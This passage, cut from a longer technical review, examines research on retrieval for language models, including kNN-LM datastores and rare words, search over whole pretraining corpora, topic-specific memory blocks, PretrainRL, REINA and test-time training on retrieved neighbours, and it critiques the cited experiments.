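This arithmetic also exposes a weakness in the comparison by word frequency. Nishida and colleagues averaged probabilities, whereas perplexity averages their logarithms. Suppose a rare word occurs twice, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 from the model and 0.1 and 0.3 from the neighbours. The model has the higher average, 0.30 compared with 0.20, so this method would count the neighbours as harmful. But mixing changes the two probabilities to 0.475 and 0.076, which lowers perplexity on the word almost eightfold. Nishida and colleagues note that the two measures are not identical, though they expect similar trends. Their result shows that the neighbours lower the average probability of rare words, but not that they raise perplexity on those words.

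The study also counts tokens, which can be fragments of words, whereas the original claim by Khandelwal and colleagues was about names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. An unusual surname may consist of two common fragments and would then count as common. The team suggests extending the analysis to whole words and phrases, which would settle this. Rare words also do not necessarily follow rare contexts. The correlation between the frequency of a token and that of the words just before it was between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on how many words the team counted. A datastore could therefore help after rare contexts without helping to predict rare words.

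The team found no particular improvement after rare contexts either, but they judged rarity by at most the last five tokens. Khandelwal's passage about Joseph Warbrick's rugby tour ends with the very common string "on the", but the passage as a whole has an unusual subject, which a count of short strings would miss.

The choice of model matters more for a store of training examples. GPT2-XL had not trained on Wikipedia, so the experiment tested whether new text helps with rare words. It did not test whether a second look at the model's own training text helps with words the model saw only once, which the authors leave to future work. GPT2-XL also dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. A stronger model would probably predict many of these words better, so the neighbours would help less, but its embeddings might also place rare words better.

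A few individual examples show the reverse of the pattern in the averages. Wei and colleagues report that, in a passage on the Korean War, the model gave the surname "Bradley" a probability of 0.01, while a datastore gave it 0.74. For the word "in", the model gave 0.65 and the datastore 0.01. But the paper gives only four such examples, chosen to illustrate the idea that datastores are good at rare knowledge.

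In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) report stronger evidence that a datastore helps. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence had the higher probability. The pairs tested subject-verb agreement, questions with words such as "who", and relative clauses. The content words in each pair were either rare (an average frequency below 1,000) or common (above 10,000). On relative clauses with rare words, GPT2-XL chose correctly only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and a datastore raised this to 70%. With common words, accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. Agreement accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with rare words and fell from 96% to 95% with common ones. The gap between rare and common words narrowed for every kind of sentence, in both GPT2-XL and a small model trained on 50 million words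 of child-directed speech, but it never closed.

These results are compatible with the low probabilities for rare words, because a grammar test compares the probabilities of two sentences. If a rare noun appears in both, leaving it out of the neighbours lowers both probabilities by about the same factor. The result depends mainly on where the sentences differ, such as "is" or "are" after the noun. Neighbours can help with that if they contain the same construction, even with other words. Liu and Kim found that rare-word pairs gained most when the retrieved sentences had a matching structure. Searching by word meaning alone gave little benefit and often made accuracy worse. The best setting also differed, with 16 neighbours beating 1,024 for rare words in all three kinds of sentence. The study is thus evidence that a datastore helps a model handle the text around a rare word, but it does not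 test whether a datastore helps to produce the word itself.

### Better perplexity without better answers

A user may not benefit even when the datastore improves predictions. Geng, Zhao and Rush tested this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* with three more recent models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They built two datastores. Wiki held 610 million tokens and, despite its name, was about three quarters news, along with Wikipedia articles and reviews. Math held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. For each combination of model and datastore, they chose the λ and k that gave the lowest perplexity, and the chosen λ was always 0.1 or 0.2.

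A datastore from the same field as the test text lowered perplexity for all three models. Llama-2's fell from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia text and from 7.90 to 7.23 on mathematics. A datastore from the wrong field raised it to 11.33 on Wikipedia text and 8.75 on mathematics. Much of the gain on Wikipedia text seems to have come from passages that appeared in both the datastore and the test documents. After the team removed test documents that shared any string of eight tokens with the datastore, using the datastore lowered Llama-2's perplexity only from 13.63 to 13.45 and raised Mistral's slightly, from 12.58 to 12.72.

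They then ran the models on 20 tasks. They call nine of these memory-intensive, meaning a system can solve them largely by matching patterns. These tasks involve judging whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, or what a text is about. The other eleven require more reasoning and include questions whose answers are in Wikipedia (Natural Questions), questions that combine facts from two articles (HotpotQA), school science and mathematics problems, and tests of common sense.

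On the memory-intensive tasks, the Wiki datastore raised the score in 18 of the 27 combinations of task and model and lowered it in five, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. On the reasoning tasks, it lowered the score in 27 of 33 combinations, by about 0.6 points on average. Both patterns were statistically significant, but the changes were small because λ is small. Some of the largest drops were for Llama-2, which fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on multi-step arithmetic and from 41.8% to 38.3% on difficult science questions.

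The gains on the easier tasks are not clear evidence of recall, either. In one example, a model with the mathematics datastore correctly labelled a film review as positive. The neighbours that helped it came from sentences such as one about test scores, in which "positive" follows "higher scores indicate a more". The authors call this success coincidental.

Copying single words from similar contexts also explains many of the errors. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in the series *Stargate SG-1* and guest-starred in *Twin Peaks*. Llama-2 by itself gave the right answer, Don S. Davis. The combined system retrieved neighbours from passages about the cast of *Stargate SG-1*, each of which matched half of the question, and answered "Michael Shanks". The formula gives the system no way to check the cast list in one passage against another passage.

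Frequent names also cause errors. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the system began its answer with "Terry" and continued with "Gilliam", because the news articles in the datastore often mention Terry Gilliam. This fits the results on word frequency, because a frequent continuation has many datastore entries that together can outweigh the right one.

### When the neighbours include the right answer

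Poor retrieval could explain these failures, so Geng and colleagues also tested the system with perfect retrieval. They built datastores from the questions and answers in three of the test sets, which guaranteed that the correct answer was among the neighbours.

| Test set | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity, with the datastore | Score, model alone | Score, with the datastore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
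| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Scores rose a great deal but stayed below 50 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The authors conclude that failed retrieval cannot fully explain the weak reasoning, and that perfect retrieval gives an upper bound on reasoning performance. The perplexities suggest a simpler explanation for part of this result. The scores without a datastore are those of Llama-3, for which λ was 0.1 in the main experiments. With that λ, even if all the neighbours agree on the right word, it is guaranteed a probability of only 0.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of 10. The reported values are just below 10, so the neighbours were apparently almost always right but had a weight of only 0.1 in the prediction.

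A weight of λ = 0.1 on the neighbours is often too small to change the answer. If all the neighbours agree on the right word, its final probability is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the model's probability for it, while a wrong word keeps 0.9 times its own. The wrong word still wins if the model preferred it by more than 0.11. Multiple-choice answers are easier to correct, since the right option only has to beat a few listed alternatives, most of which have low probability under the model. This may be why the score on OpenbookQA reached 95.6%. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than about the effect of a fixed λ that is too small to correct a confident model.

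A larger fixed λ would not help. Using the ordinary Wiki datastore, the team searched for the λ that gave the correct answers the highest probability, and found that it was about zero for all three of these test sets and between 0.09 and 0.22 for three sets of reviews. Real neighbours are wrong so often on the reasoning questions that any constant weight does more harm than good, so a useful system would have to judge case by case when to trust them.

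### Larger datastores and other remedies

Geng and colleagues did not have the resources for a datastore of more than 610 million tokens, and thought a larger one was unlikely to help. Tests by Wei and colleagues support that view. With a datastore of 5 billion tokens from Wikipedia, Mistral-7B improved only from 20.6% to 21.1% on Natural Questions and from 21.0% to 21.2% on HotpotQA, and Llama-2 did not improve on either. Their network that imitates the neighbours raised Mistral-7B to 25.2% on Natural Questions and 24.1% on HotpotQA, but again they tuned the mixing weight only for the network.

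Larger imitating networks have improved recall more clearly than reasoning. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei and colleagues gave each of three Pythia models a memory of its own size. Average scores rose by 4.6 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 1.7 points on HotpotQA. But attaching a memory doubles the number of weights, so a fairer comparison is between a pair of networks with 1.4 billion weights each and a single model with 2.8 billion. The pair scored higher on TriviaQA (10.1% against 8.3%) but slightly lower on HotpotQA (8.4% against 8.8%). On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the memories made almost no difference, but all the systems scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

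For rare words, Nishida and colleagues suggest giving more weight to neighbours whose value is an uncommon word, adjusting the embeddings for word frequency and compressing the keys less crudely. Liu and Kim also propose taking rarity into account. Neither team tested its suggestions. Extra weight for uncommon words would reduce the competition from common ones, but it would favour a wrong uncommon word, such as "Perl" in the passage about FreeBSD, as much as the right one.

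Questions that combine several facts need a system that can use the retrieved passages together, as retrieval-augmented generation does. Wei and colleagues tested this with the same Wikipedia text by placing the five best-matching passages in the input. Mistral-7B's score on HotpotQA rose from 21.0% to 29.8%, a far larger gain than with the datastore or the imitating network. But Llama-2's score fell from 22.7% to 19.6% on HotpotQA and from 23.2% to 14.6% on Natural Questions, so the benefit depended heavily on how well the model used the passages.

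## Searching the whole pretraining corpus at test time

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models on a corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens, then used retrieval-augmented generation to search the entire corpus while the models answered questions. The corpus was about 240 times the size of the 5-billion-token datastore that Wei and colleagues used. Retrieval raised scores as much as several times more training would have. The work builds on two 2022 papers about how well models recall rare facts.

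### How recall depends on frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 matching documents the team read, one per question, contained enough information for an answer. Another 27% contained some relevant information.

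People with the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test for a causal effect, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus, then trained another on the same corpus minus the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly lowered accuracy on facts that were common in the corpus. It made little difference for rare facts, because the original model already failed on most of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy on common facts depends on the many documents about them, but weak evidence about what a single document contributes.

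Larger models recalled more rare facts, but the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates so far beyond the data, and the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Collecting other web text would probably not help much either, because facts that were rare in one of the five corpora were usually rare in the others.

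Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval helped more. They used BM25, a keyword search that gives extra weight to words found in few documents, to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to the input. Accuracy improved on facts of every frequency, especially rare ones. When they instead supplied a paragraph known to contain the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had.

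In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured both a drawback of retrieval and its benefit for questions about little-known subjects. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each question's subject is. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A model with 2.7 billion weights beat GPT-3 on these questions when given one retrieved paragraph.

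Adding the retrieved paragraph changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of all questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Retrieval did the most harm on well-known subjects, so Mallen and colleagues tried using it only for subjects below a popularity threshold, set separately for each type of question. Their best system combined this rule with background paragraphs that GPT-3 wrote itself, and scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best system that treated all questions alike.

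### Training on a corpus and then searching it

Both of these papers searched Wikipedia, whereas Fang and colleagues searched all of their training data. Their corpus combines two filtered web crawls, DCLM and FineWeb-edu, with Wikipedia, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and several mathematics collections. They trained five models on it, ranging from one with 6.4 billion weights trained on 147 billion tokens to one with 77.8 billion weights trained on 1.57 trillion.

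For each question, a small embedding model with 0.6 billion weights finds the 100 nearest documents. Another small model, called a reranker, sorts them by relevance, and the system adds the best few to the main model's input along with the question. The reranker is more accurate because it processes each document together with the question, while a document's embedding has to serve for every possible question. But reranking is far too slow to run on the whole corpus.

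The main test was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Weights | Training compute (operations) | MMLU, model alone | MMLU, with retrieval | Compute ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 |
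| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 |

The compute ratio estimates how much more training a model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. To calculate it, the team fitted a curve to the scores of the models alone:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + exp(−0.80 × (log₁₀ C − 22.39)))

where C is the training compute, 0.25 is the score from guessing, and the highest possible score is 0.94 because some MMLU questions have errors. The curve reaches 60.6%, the smallest model's score with retrieval, at 2.98 × 10²² operations. That is 5.28 times the compute the team spent on that model.

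The ratio averages 4.86 and is lowest for the largest model, so Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps less as models grow. Some of the variation comes from how the ratio is calculated. Without retrieval, the 12.6-billion model scored above the fitted curve, which inflates its ratio, and the largest model scored below it, which lowers its ratio. Taking both scores for each model from the curve gives ratios of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, a decline that levels off. However, retrieval lowered the number of errors by about 23% for all five models, so by that measure its benefit did not decline.

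The ratios leave out the compute used for retrieval, which requires first embedding the corpus, then running a search and processing a longer input for each answer. Embedding 1.2 trillion tokens with the 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute but only 0.2% of the largest's.

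### Copied test questions and unseen text

The gain would be less interesting if the search were only finding copies of the test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in their corpus. They repeated the tests after dropping every document that shared a string of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem. The gain on MMLU barely changed, and the one on MATH-500 shrank but was still substantial. This filter can miss a reworded question or the same problem with different numbers.

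Retrieval might also have helped by giving the models text they had not trained on. The smallest model trained on 147 billion tokens, about an eighth of the corpus, but could retrieve from all of it. For each model, the team therefore searched only a random sample of each source, equal in size to the part that model had trained on. Scores on MMLU and MATH-500 were similar to those with the full corpus.

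For the smallest model, Fang and colleagues also searched exactly the text it had trained on. Its MMLU score was 58.6%, compared with 48.7% without retrieval and 60.6% with the full corpus. About 10 of the 12 points therefore came from retrieving text the model had already trained on. It had seen most of those documents only once, when weights retain the least. Nishida and colleagues had left a similar comparison to future work, but for rare words rather than exam questions. Fang and colleagues did not run the exact-text test on the larger models, which trained on some of their sources several times.

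### SimpleQA and its dependence on Wikipedia

In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues used the same corpus for retrieval with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. This is a less clean test of reuse because Meta has not published Llama's training data, although much of it probably overlaps with the corpus. The benchmarks included GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions.

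| System | SimpleQA | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama alone | 1.5% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| With retrieval | 65.7% | 76.6% | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| With retrieval and reranking | 74.0% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| With retrieval, reranking and majority voting | not applicable | 81.0% | 64.3% | 36.1% |

Majority voting means running the model several times and taking its most common answer. Voting alone raised the MMLU score to 75.3%, so retrieval and voting each contributed several points to the 81.0%. Voting doesn't improve SimpleQA scores, because the model usually either has the fact or doesn't.

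The rise on SimpleQA from 1.5% to 74.0% is by far the largest in the study, but it depends on the answers being in the corpus. The team did not filter out overlapping text for this test, since a document has to state the fact to be useful. More than 70% of the answers are on Wikipedia, and the scores closely followed how much of Wikipedia the models could search. When each of the five models searched only as much text as it had trained on, SimpleQA scores jumped between the second-smallest and third-smallest models. The two smallest had trained on only part of Wikipedia, while the other three had trained on all of it at least once.

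The way software extracts text from web pages made a large difference. Llama scored 55.4% with a widely used copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, and 69.0% with a June 2025 copy that the team extracted themselves. Some of the difference comes from newer articles, but a standard extraction from June 2025 reached only 59.1%. These standard copies often lack tables, lists and the summary boxes beside articles, where many dates and names appear.

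Adding the rest of the corpus, more than a trillion tokens, raised the score from 69.0% to 73.7%. Adding only the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA lists as sources raised it to 85.2%. Few of these pages were in Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages behind many training sets. For facts that appear on few pages, whether the corpus includes the right page can matter more than its size. Adding large amounts of web text to Wikipedia did little harm, barely changing the score.

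SimpleQA is only indirect evidence about rare facts. Llama's score of 1.5% shows that it had retained few of the facts tested, but Fang and colleagues did not count how many documents state each one. Their results therefore don't show whether retrieval helps as much with a fact that appears on one page as with one that appears on twenty, or much less.

### Gains in science subjects

In MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, retrieval was equivalent to 6.2 times the training compute on average, compared with 3.5 times in the social sciences and 2.5 times in the humanities. This is not the pattern we would expect if retrieval worked mainly as a memory for facts, because it should then help most in subjects that require recall. The highest ratio, 9.3, was in a mixed group that includes medicine and general knowledge.

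Fang and colleagues call the result for science surprising. They suggest that scientific knowledge is harder for models to learn during training, and that a longer input may also let the model do more processing. Another possibility is that the search finds worked solutions to similar problems, which a filter for copied strings would not remove.

The surprising result for science comes partly from measuring the benefit in compute. Science scores rise slowly with more training, so each point gained through retrieval counts as a large amount of compute. For the largest model, retrieval removed 22% of the errors in science, 28% in the social sciences and 14% in the humanities. By this measure, science still benefits more than the humanities but no longer more than the social sciences.

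The gains in individual subjects show no clear division between recall and reasoning. For the smallest model, the biggest gains included medical genetics (21.1 points), philosophy (17.9) and high-school physics (16.9). When the search covered only a sample equal in size to the model's training text, the gain in medical genetics was still 19.5 points, but the gain in physics fell to 5.7. This suggests that much of the help in physics came from documents the model had not seen. But some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a difference in one subject could be chance.

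Retrieval with reranking also helped Llama unevenly on GPQA, raising its score from 28.3% to 36.0% in physics, from 26.4% to 28.6% in chemistry and from 46.2% to only 46.7% in biology.

Retrieval and larger models also corrected many of the same kinds of question. Among the questions that the 6.4-billion-parameter model got wrong, Fang and colleagues compared those that only retrieval corrected with those that only the 12.6-billion-parameter model corrected. Professional law and psychology were the most common subjects in both groups. Doubling the model's size changed 39.7% of all its answers, whereas retrieval changed 28.1%. The team takes this to mean that when retrieval fails to help, the model has usually ignored the documents rather than been misled by them. That differs from GPT-3 on PopQA, where bad paragraphs turned one answer in ten from right to wrong. The models and tests differ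 too much to show which pattern is more typical.

### Rare names in the search itself

A search can also fail on rare subjects because embedding models, like language models, learn from text and may give two unfamiliar names nearly the same embedding. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the PopQA questions by how well known their subjects are and checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages contained the answer. For the least-known subjects, BM25 found the answer 62.6% of the time and the best standard embedding model 55.0%. For well-known subjects, BM25 found it 53.8% of the time and the same embedding model 89.9%. When asked where Pope John XIX was born, an embedding model called Contriever retrieved a passage about John X of Antioch.

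The team then trained Contriever on 22,000 additional questions about little-known subjects. They selected questions whose text another model could reconstruct from the embedding, expecting these to be easier to learn. Success on the least-known subjects rose from 52.3% to 74.5%. Training on randomly chosen questions about such subjects raised it to 66.8%, so most of the improvement came from training on rare names. The new questions imitated PopQA's format, so the improvement may be smaller for questions worded differently. Names with unusual spellings still caused many failures, and sending some questions to BM25 instead raised success to 79.1%.

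Better search improved GPT-3.5's answers, mostly for little-known subjects. On questions about the least-known subjects, it answered 22.7% correctly without retrieval, 29.7% with the original Contriever and 41.4% with the trained one. For well-known subjects, the trained version added less than two points to a score of 50.3%. Fang and colleagues also searched by embedding, so their system may have the same weakness, although their embedding model is newer and they used a reranker.

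### Blocks of parameters for rare topics

A system can retrieve parts of the model instead of text. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026), a small language model called the anchor runs on every input. The system also has a bank of additional weights, divided into blocks for different topics, and attaches only a few blocks at a time.

The team defined the topics by embedding the 3.2 billion documents in DCLM and sorting them into 16 clusters. They split each cluster into 16 smaller ones and repeated this twice more, ending with 65,536 narrow clusters. The system embeds a question, finds the closest cluster at each level and adds the blocks for those clusters to the feed-forward parts of the anchor. Only the first three levels had blocks in the main experiments. A model with 160 million weights fetched 18 million more for each question from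 a bank of 4.6 billion.

During training, likewise, a document updates only the anchor and its own clusters' blocks. This is meant to protect rare facts from later training on unrelated text. A block at the third level receives about one update for every 4,096 the anchor receives, and those updates come from similar documents.

The team tested this on seven question sets that require specific knowledge. For a fair comparison, they also trained a general-purpose block of the same size that the system could attach to every input.

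| Anchor | Original model | With the general-purpose block | With blocks chosen by topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million weights | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million weights | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion weights | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Choosing blocks by topic thus improved scores by about four points. The effect was much larger in a test on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. On the 20% of elements that appear least often in DCLM, the model with 1.4 billion weights scored 17% alone and 83% with the memory. But that group has only about 24 elements, and pages about different elements are similar enough to share many blocks, which suits the design. Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, scored 96.6% on all the elements without a memory. Even a rare element probably appears in many of the 3.2 billion documents, so this does not test facts that appear only once.

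Pouransari and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary retrieval from DCLM, and their results conflict with those of Fang and colleagues. In a test without examples in the prompt, their model with 1.4 billion weights scored 46.9% by itself, 46.1% with documents retrieved from DCLM, 49.2% with text retrieved from Wikipedia and 52.4% with the memory. They suggest that retrieval from DCLM failed because of the corpus's low quality, but Fang and colleagues raised Llama's MMLU score from 71.6% to 76.4% by searching only DCLM. It more likely failed because Pouransari's team used a much weaker embedding model, no reranker, and small models without instruction tuning. They acknowledge that a better retrieval system is possible with such tuning.

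The model with 410 million weights scored 45.7% with both Wikipedia retrieval and the memory, compared with 41.6% with retrieval alone and 44.5% with the memory alone. The largest model's memory takes up 42 gigabytes, while the DCLM datastore takes up 70 terabytes. But developers cannot delete a single document from the memory bank and can only block or retrain a whole topic. When the team blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank for the model with 410 million weights, that model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%.

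### Training directly on rare facts

Another way to keep rare facts in the weights is to train the model on them deliberately. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that common answers crowd out rare ones. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to say "red" after "shoes are" whatever the brand. They found that Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right answer to only 13% of PopQA questions, although the right answer was among its 50 most likely answers for 32%.

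The paper's example of such buried knowledge is not very convincing. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. A model could produce that answer by adding a word to the name in the question, without having learned the fact.

The method, called PretrainRL, lowers the probability of the common wrong answers while raising that of the right one. The team first has the model list its likeliest answers to each type of question and keeps the 20 most frequent. Each training example then pairs the right answer with a wrong one from this list, and training minimises

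loss = −log σ(β × (r_right − r_wrong)) + λ × (ordinary next-word loss on the question and right answer)

Here r is the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to a difference between the two answers, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary training loss. The first term is small when the right answer has gained more probability than the wrong one. Lowering both probabilities can also reduce this term, as long as the wrong one falls further. The ordinary training loss prevents this because it decreases as the right answer's probability rises.

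On PopQA, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.1% to 37.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 19.4% to 63.4%. Ordinary training on the same facts brought the smaller model to 30.0%, so most of its gain came from seeing the answers again. Using only the term that compares answers lowered its score to 9.7%.

These scores measure how well the models memorised the answers. The team appears to have trained on the same PopQA questions it used for testing, and the paper describes no separate test set. If so, the results show how hard it is to store rare facts in weights. After three passes through the questions, with five wrong answers for each, Qwen3-4B still failed on more than 60% of the questions. On EntityQuestions, a larger set of similar questions, its score rose only from 16.4% to 28.2%.

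Liu and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline in other abilities after this training, but Qwen3-4B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 83.6% to 81.0%, while its score on another mathematics test rose. Ordinary fine-tuning did far more damage, leaving the model able to solve almost none of the school problems. PretrainRL also requires a list of the facts in advance, whereas a datastore can hold facts that nobody has thought to turn into questions.

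### Frontier models in 2026

The most detailed of these results come from models that are small or old by the standards of 2026. Larger and newer models store more facts, so there are fewer missing facts for retrieval to supply. But in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that failures on infrequent and specialised knowledge have persisted as models have grown. Liu and colleagues likewise found that several leading commercial models did poorly on PopQA without retrieval.

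Neither paper compares the same frontier model with and without search, so neither shows how much retrieval still helps the strongest systems. The best way to estimate this would be to ask one current model questions sorted by how many training documents state each answer, first without search and then with it. Outside researchers cannot count those documents for commercial models because the companies do not publish their training data.

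## Learning from retrieved training examples at the moment of use

A dataset for a single task, such as summarising news articles, is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, and each example in it comes with the right answer. In *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained on such a dataset does better if it can also look up similar examples from the dataset while answering. Their method, REINA (from "retrieving from the training data"), improved results on most of the 12 datasets they tried, usually by a small amount.

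### Labelled examples in the input

REINA stores every training example as an input and its label, which is the output the model should produce, such as a summary or a translation. For a new input, REINA uses a BM25 keyword search to find the most similar stored inputs and adds their labels to the new input. In summarisation, the model receives up to 600 tokens of the document, followed by the summaries of the five most similar training documents. For multiple-choice questions, the search runs once for each option, and the retrieved questions come with their correct answers.

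The model also trains with retrieved examples, so that it learns to use them. But every training input is in the datastore and would be its own closest match. The correct label would always appear in the model's input, and the model would learn to copy it, which would be useless on new inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the current example from the search results during training. They don't need this filter after training, because new inputs are not in the datastore.

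The models without retrieval in this table trained on the same labelled examples, so the difference comes from seeing some of them again.

| Task and dataset | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising patents (BigPatent) | ROUGE-1 | 44.9 | 60.7 |
| Summarising news in one sentence (XSum) | ROUGE-1 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| Summarising instructions (WikiHow) | ROUGE-1 | 43.4 | 44.2 |
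| Choosing the likelier explanation (aNLI) | Accuracy | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| Translating English into Turkish | BLEU | 18.4 | 18.8 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-103) | Perplexity | 12.10 | 11.36 |
| Predicting text (WikiText-2) | Perplexity | 15.11 | 15.62 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The gain on patents is so large that copying probably explains much of it. Related patents often have nearly identical abstracts, and removing the current example from the search results does not remove its near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues report improvements on all five summarisation datasets, but scores on Newsroom fell slightly for two of the three models. They suggest that results on WikiText-2 got worse because the dataset is too small to contain closely related text.

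An example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, shows a more useful kind of reuse. The question was what someone wanted the sun to do when he opened the curtains. The ordinary model chose "shine brightly". REINA retrieved a training question about the sun's effect on people indoors, with the answer "warm house", and correctly chose "warm room". Accuracy on the development questions rose from 84.0% to 88.8%, but the team also used those questions to choose between two versions of the method.

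Adding examples to the datastore can also work better than training on them. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on a second collection of news summaries as well as XSum did not improve its XSum score, but adding that collection only to the datastore raised ROUGE-1 from 46.5 to 47.5. A datastore with 160 GB of the model's pretraining text, with each document's first sentence as its summary, raised it to 47.7.

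### Training briefly on the neighbours

A program can also use retrieved examples to adjust a language model's weights for a single answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) traces this method to the 1970s, when it was called locally weighted regression. *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) applied it to language models with a datastore of the 210 million texts in the training portion of the Pile, a public collection whose 22 parts include computer code, emails and parliamentary debates.

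For each test text, their system retrieves the 50 nearest neighbours and trains the model on them one at a time, starting with the nearest. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and s₁ to s₅₀ for the neighbours, the basic update is

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(θᵢ₋₁; sᵢ)

Here L is the model's average negative log probability for the actual tokens of a text, and the gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each weight. The learning rate η sets the step size. Hardt and Sun used Adam, a standard variant of this update that adjusts the step for each weight using recent gradients. If a neighbour is too long for the model's input, the program splits it into chunks and takes one step on each. After the last step, the program evaluates the model on the test text and resets the weights to θ₀.

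For a small step of the basic kind, the change in the loss on the test text x is approximately

−η × (∇L(x) · ∇L(sᵢ))

The dot product is positive when the changes that make the neighbour easier to predict do the same for the test text. Training on an unrelated neighbour can therefore do nothing or make the prediction worse. The order of the steps also matters. Training on the nearest text last did significantly worse, even though no later step could then overwrite it.

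Hardt and Sun measured the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's probabilities. Lower is better. These are some of their results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights:

| Test text | Model alone | Neighbours in the input | Neighbours' words mixed in | Training on neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
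| Computer code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| European Parliament | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.15 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Training on the neighbours lowered the average by about a fifth. In a similar test with the smallest GPT-2, most of the gain came from the first 20 neighbours. However, the alternatives were weak. GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved text, and its short input had little room for any. The mixing method was a simplified kNN-LM that searched once for the whole text instead of once for each token.

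The search used the whole test text, including the words the model then had to predict. To measure the effect of this overlap, Hardt and Sun searched with the first half of the text and tested on the second. For the smallest GPT-2, bits per byte fell to 83% of the original value, compared with 82% when the search used the whole text, so the overlap explains little of the gain.

#### New text or a second look

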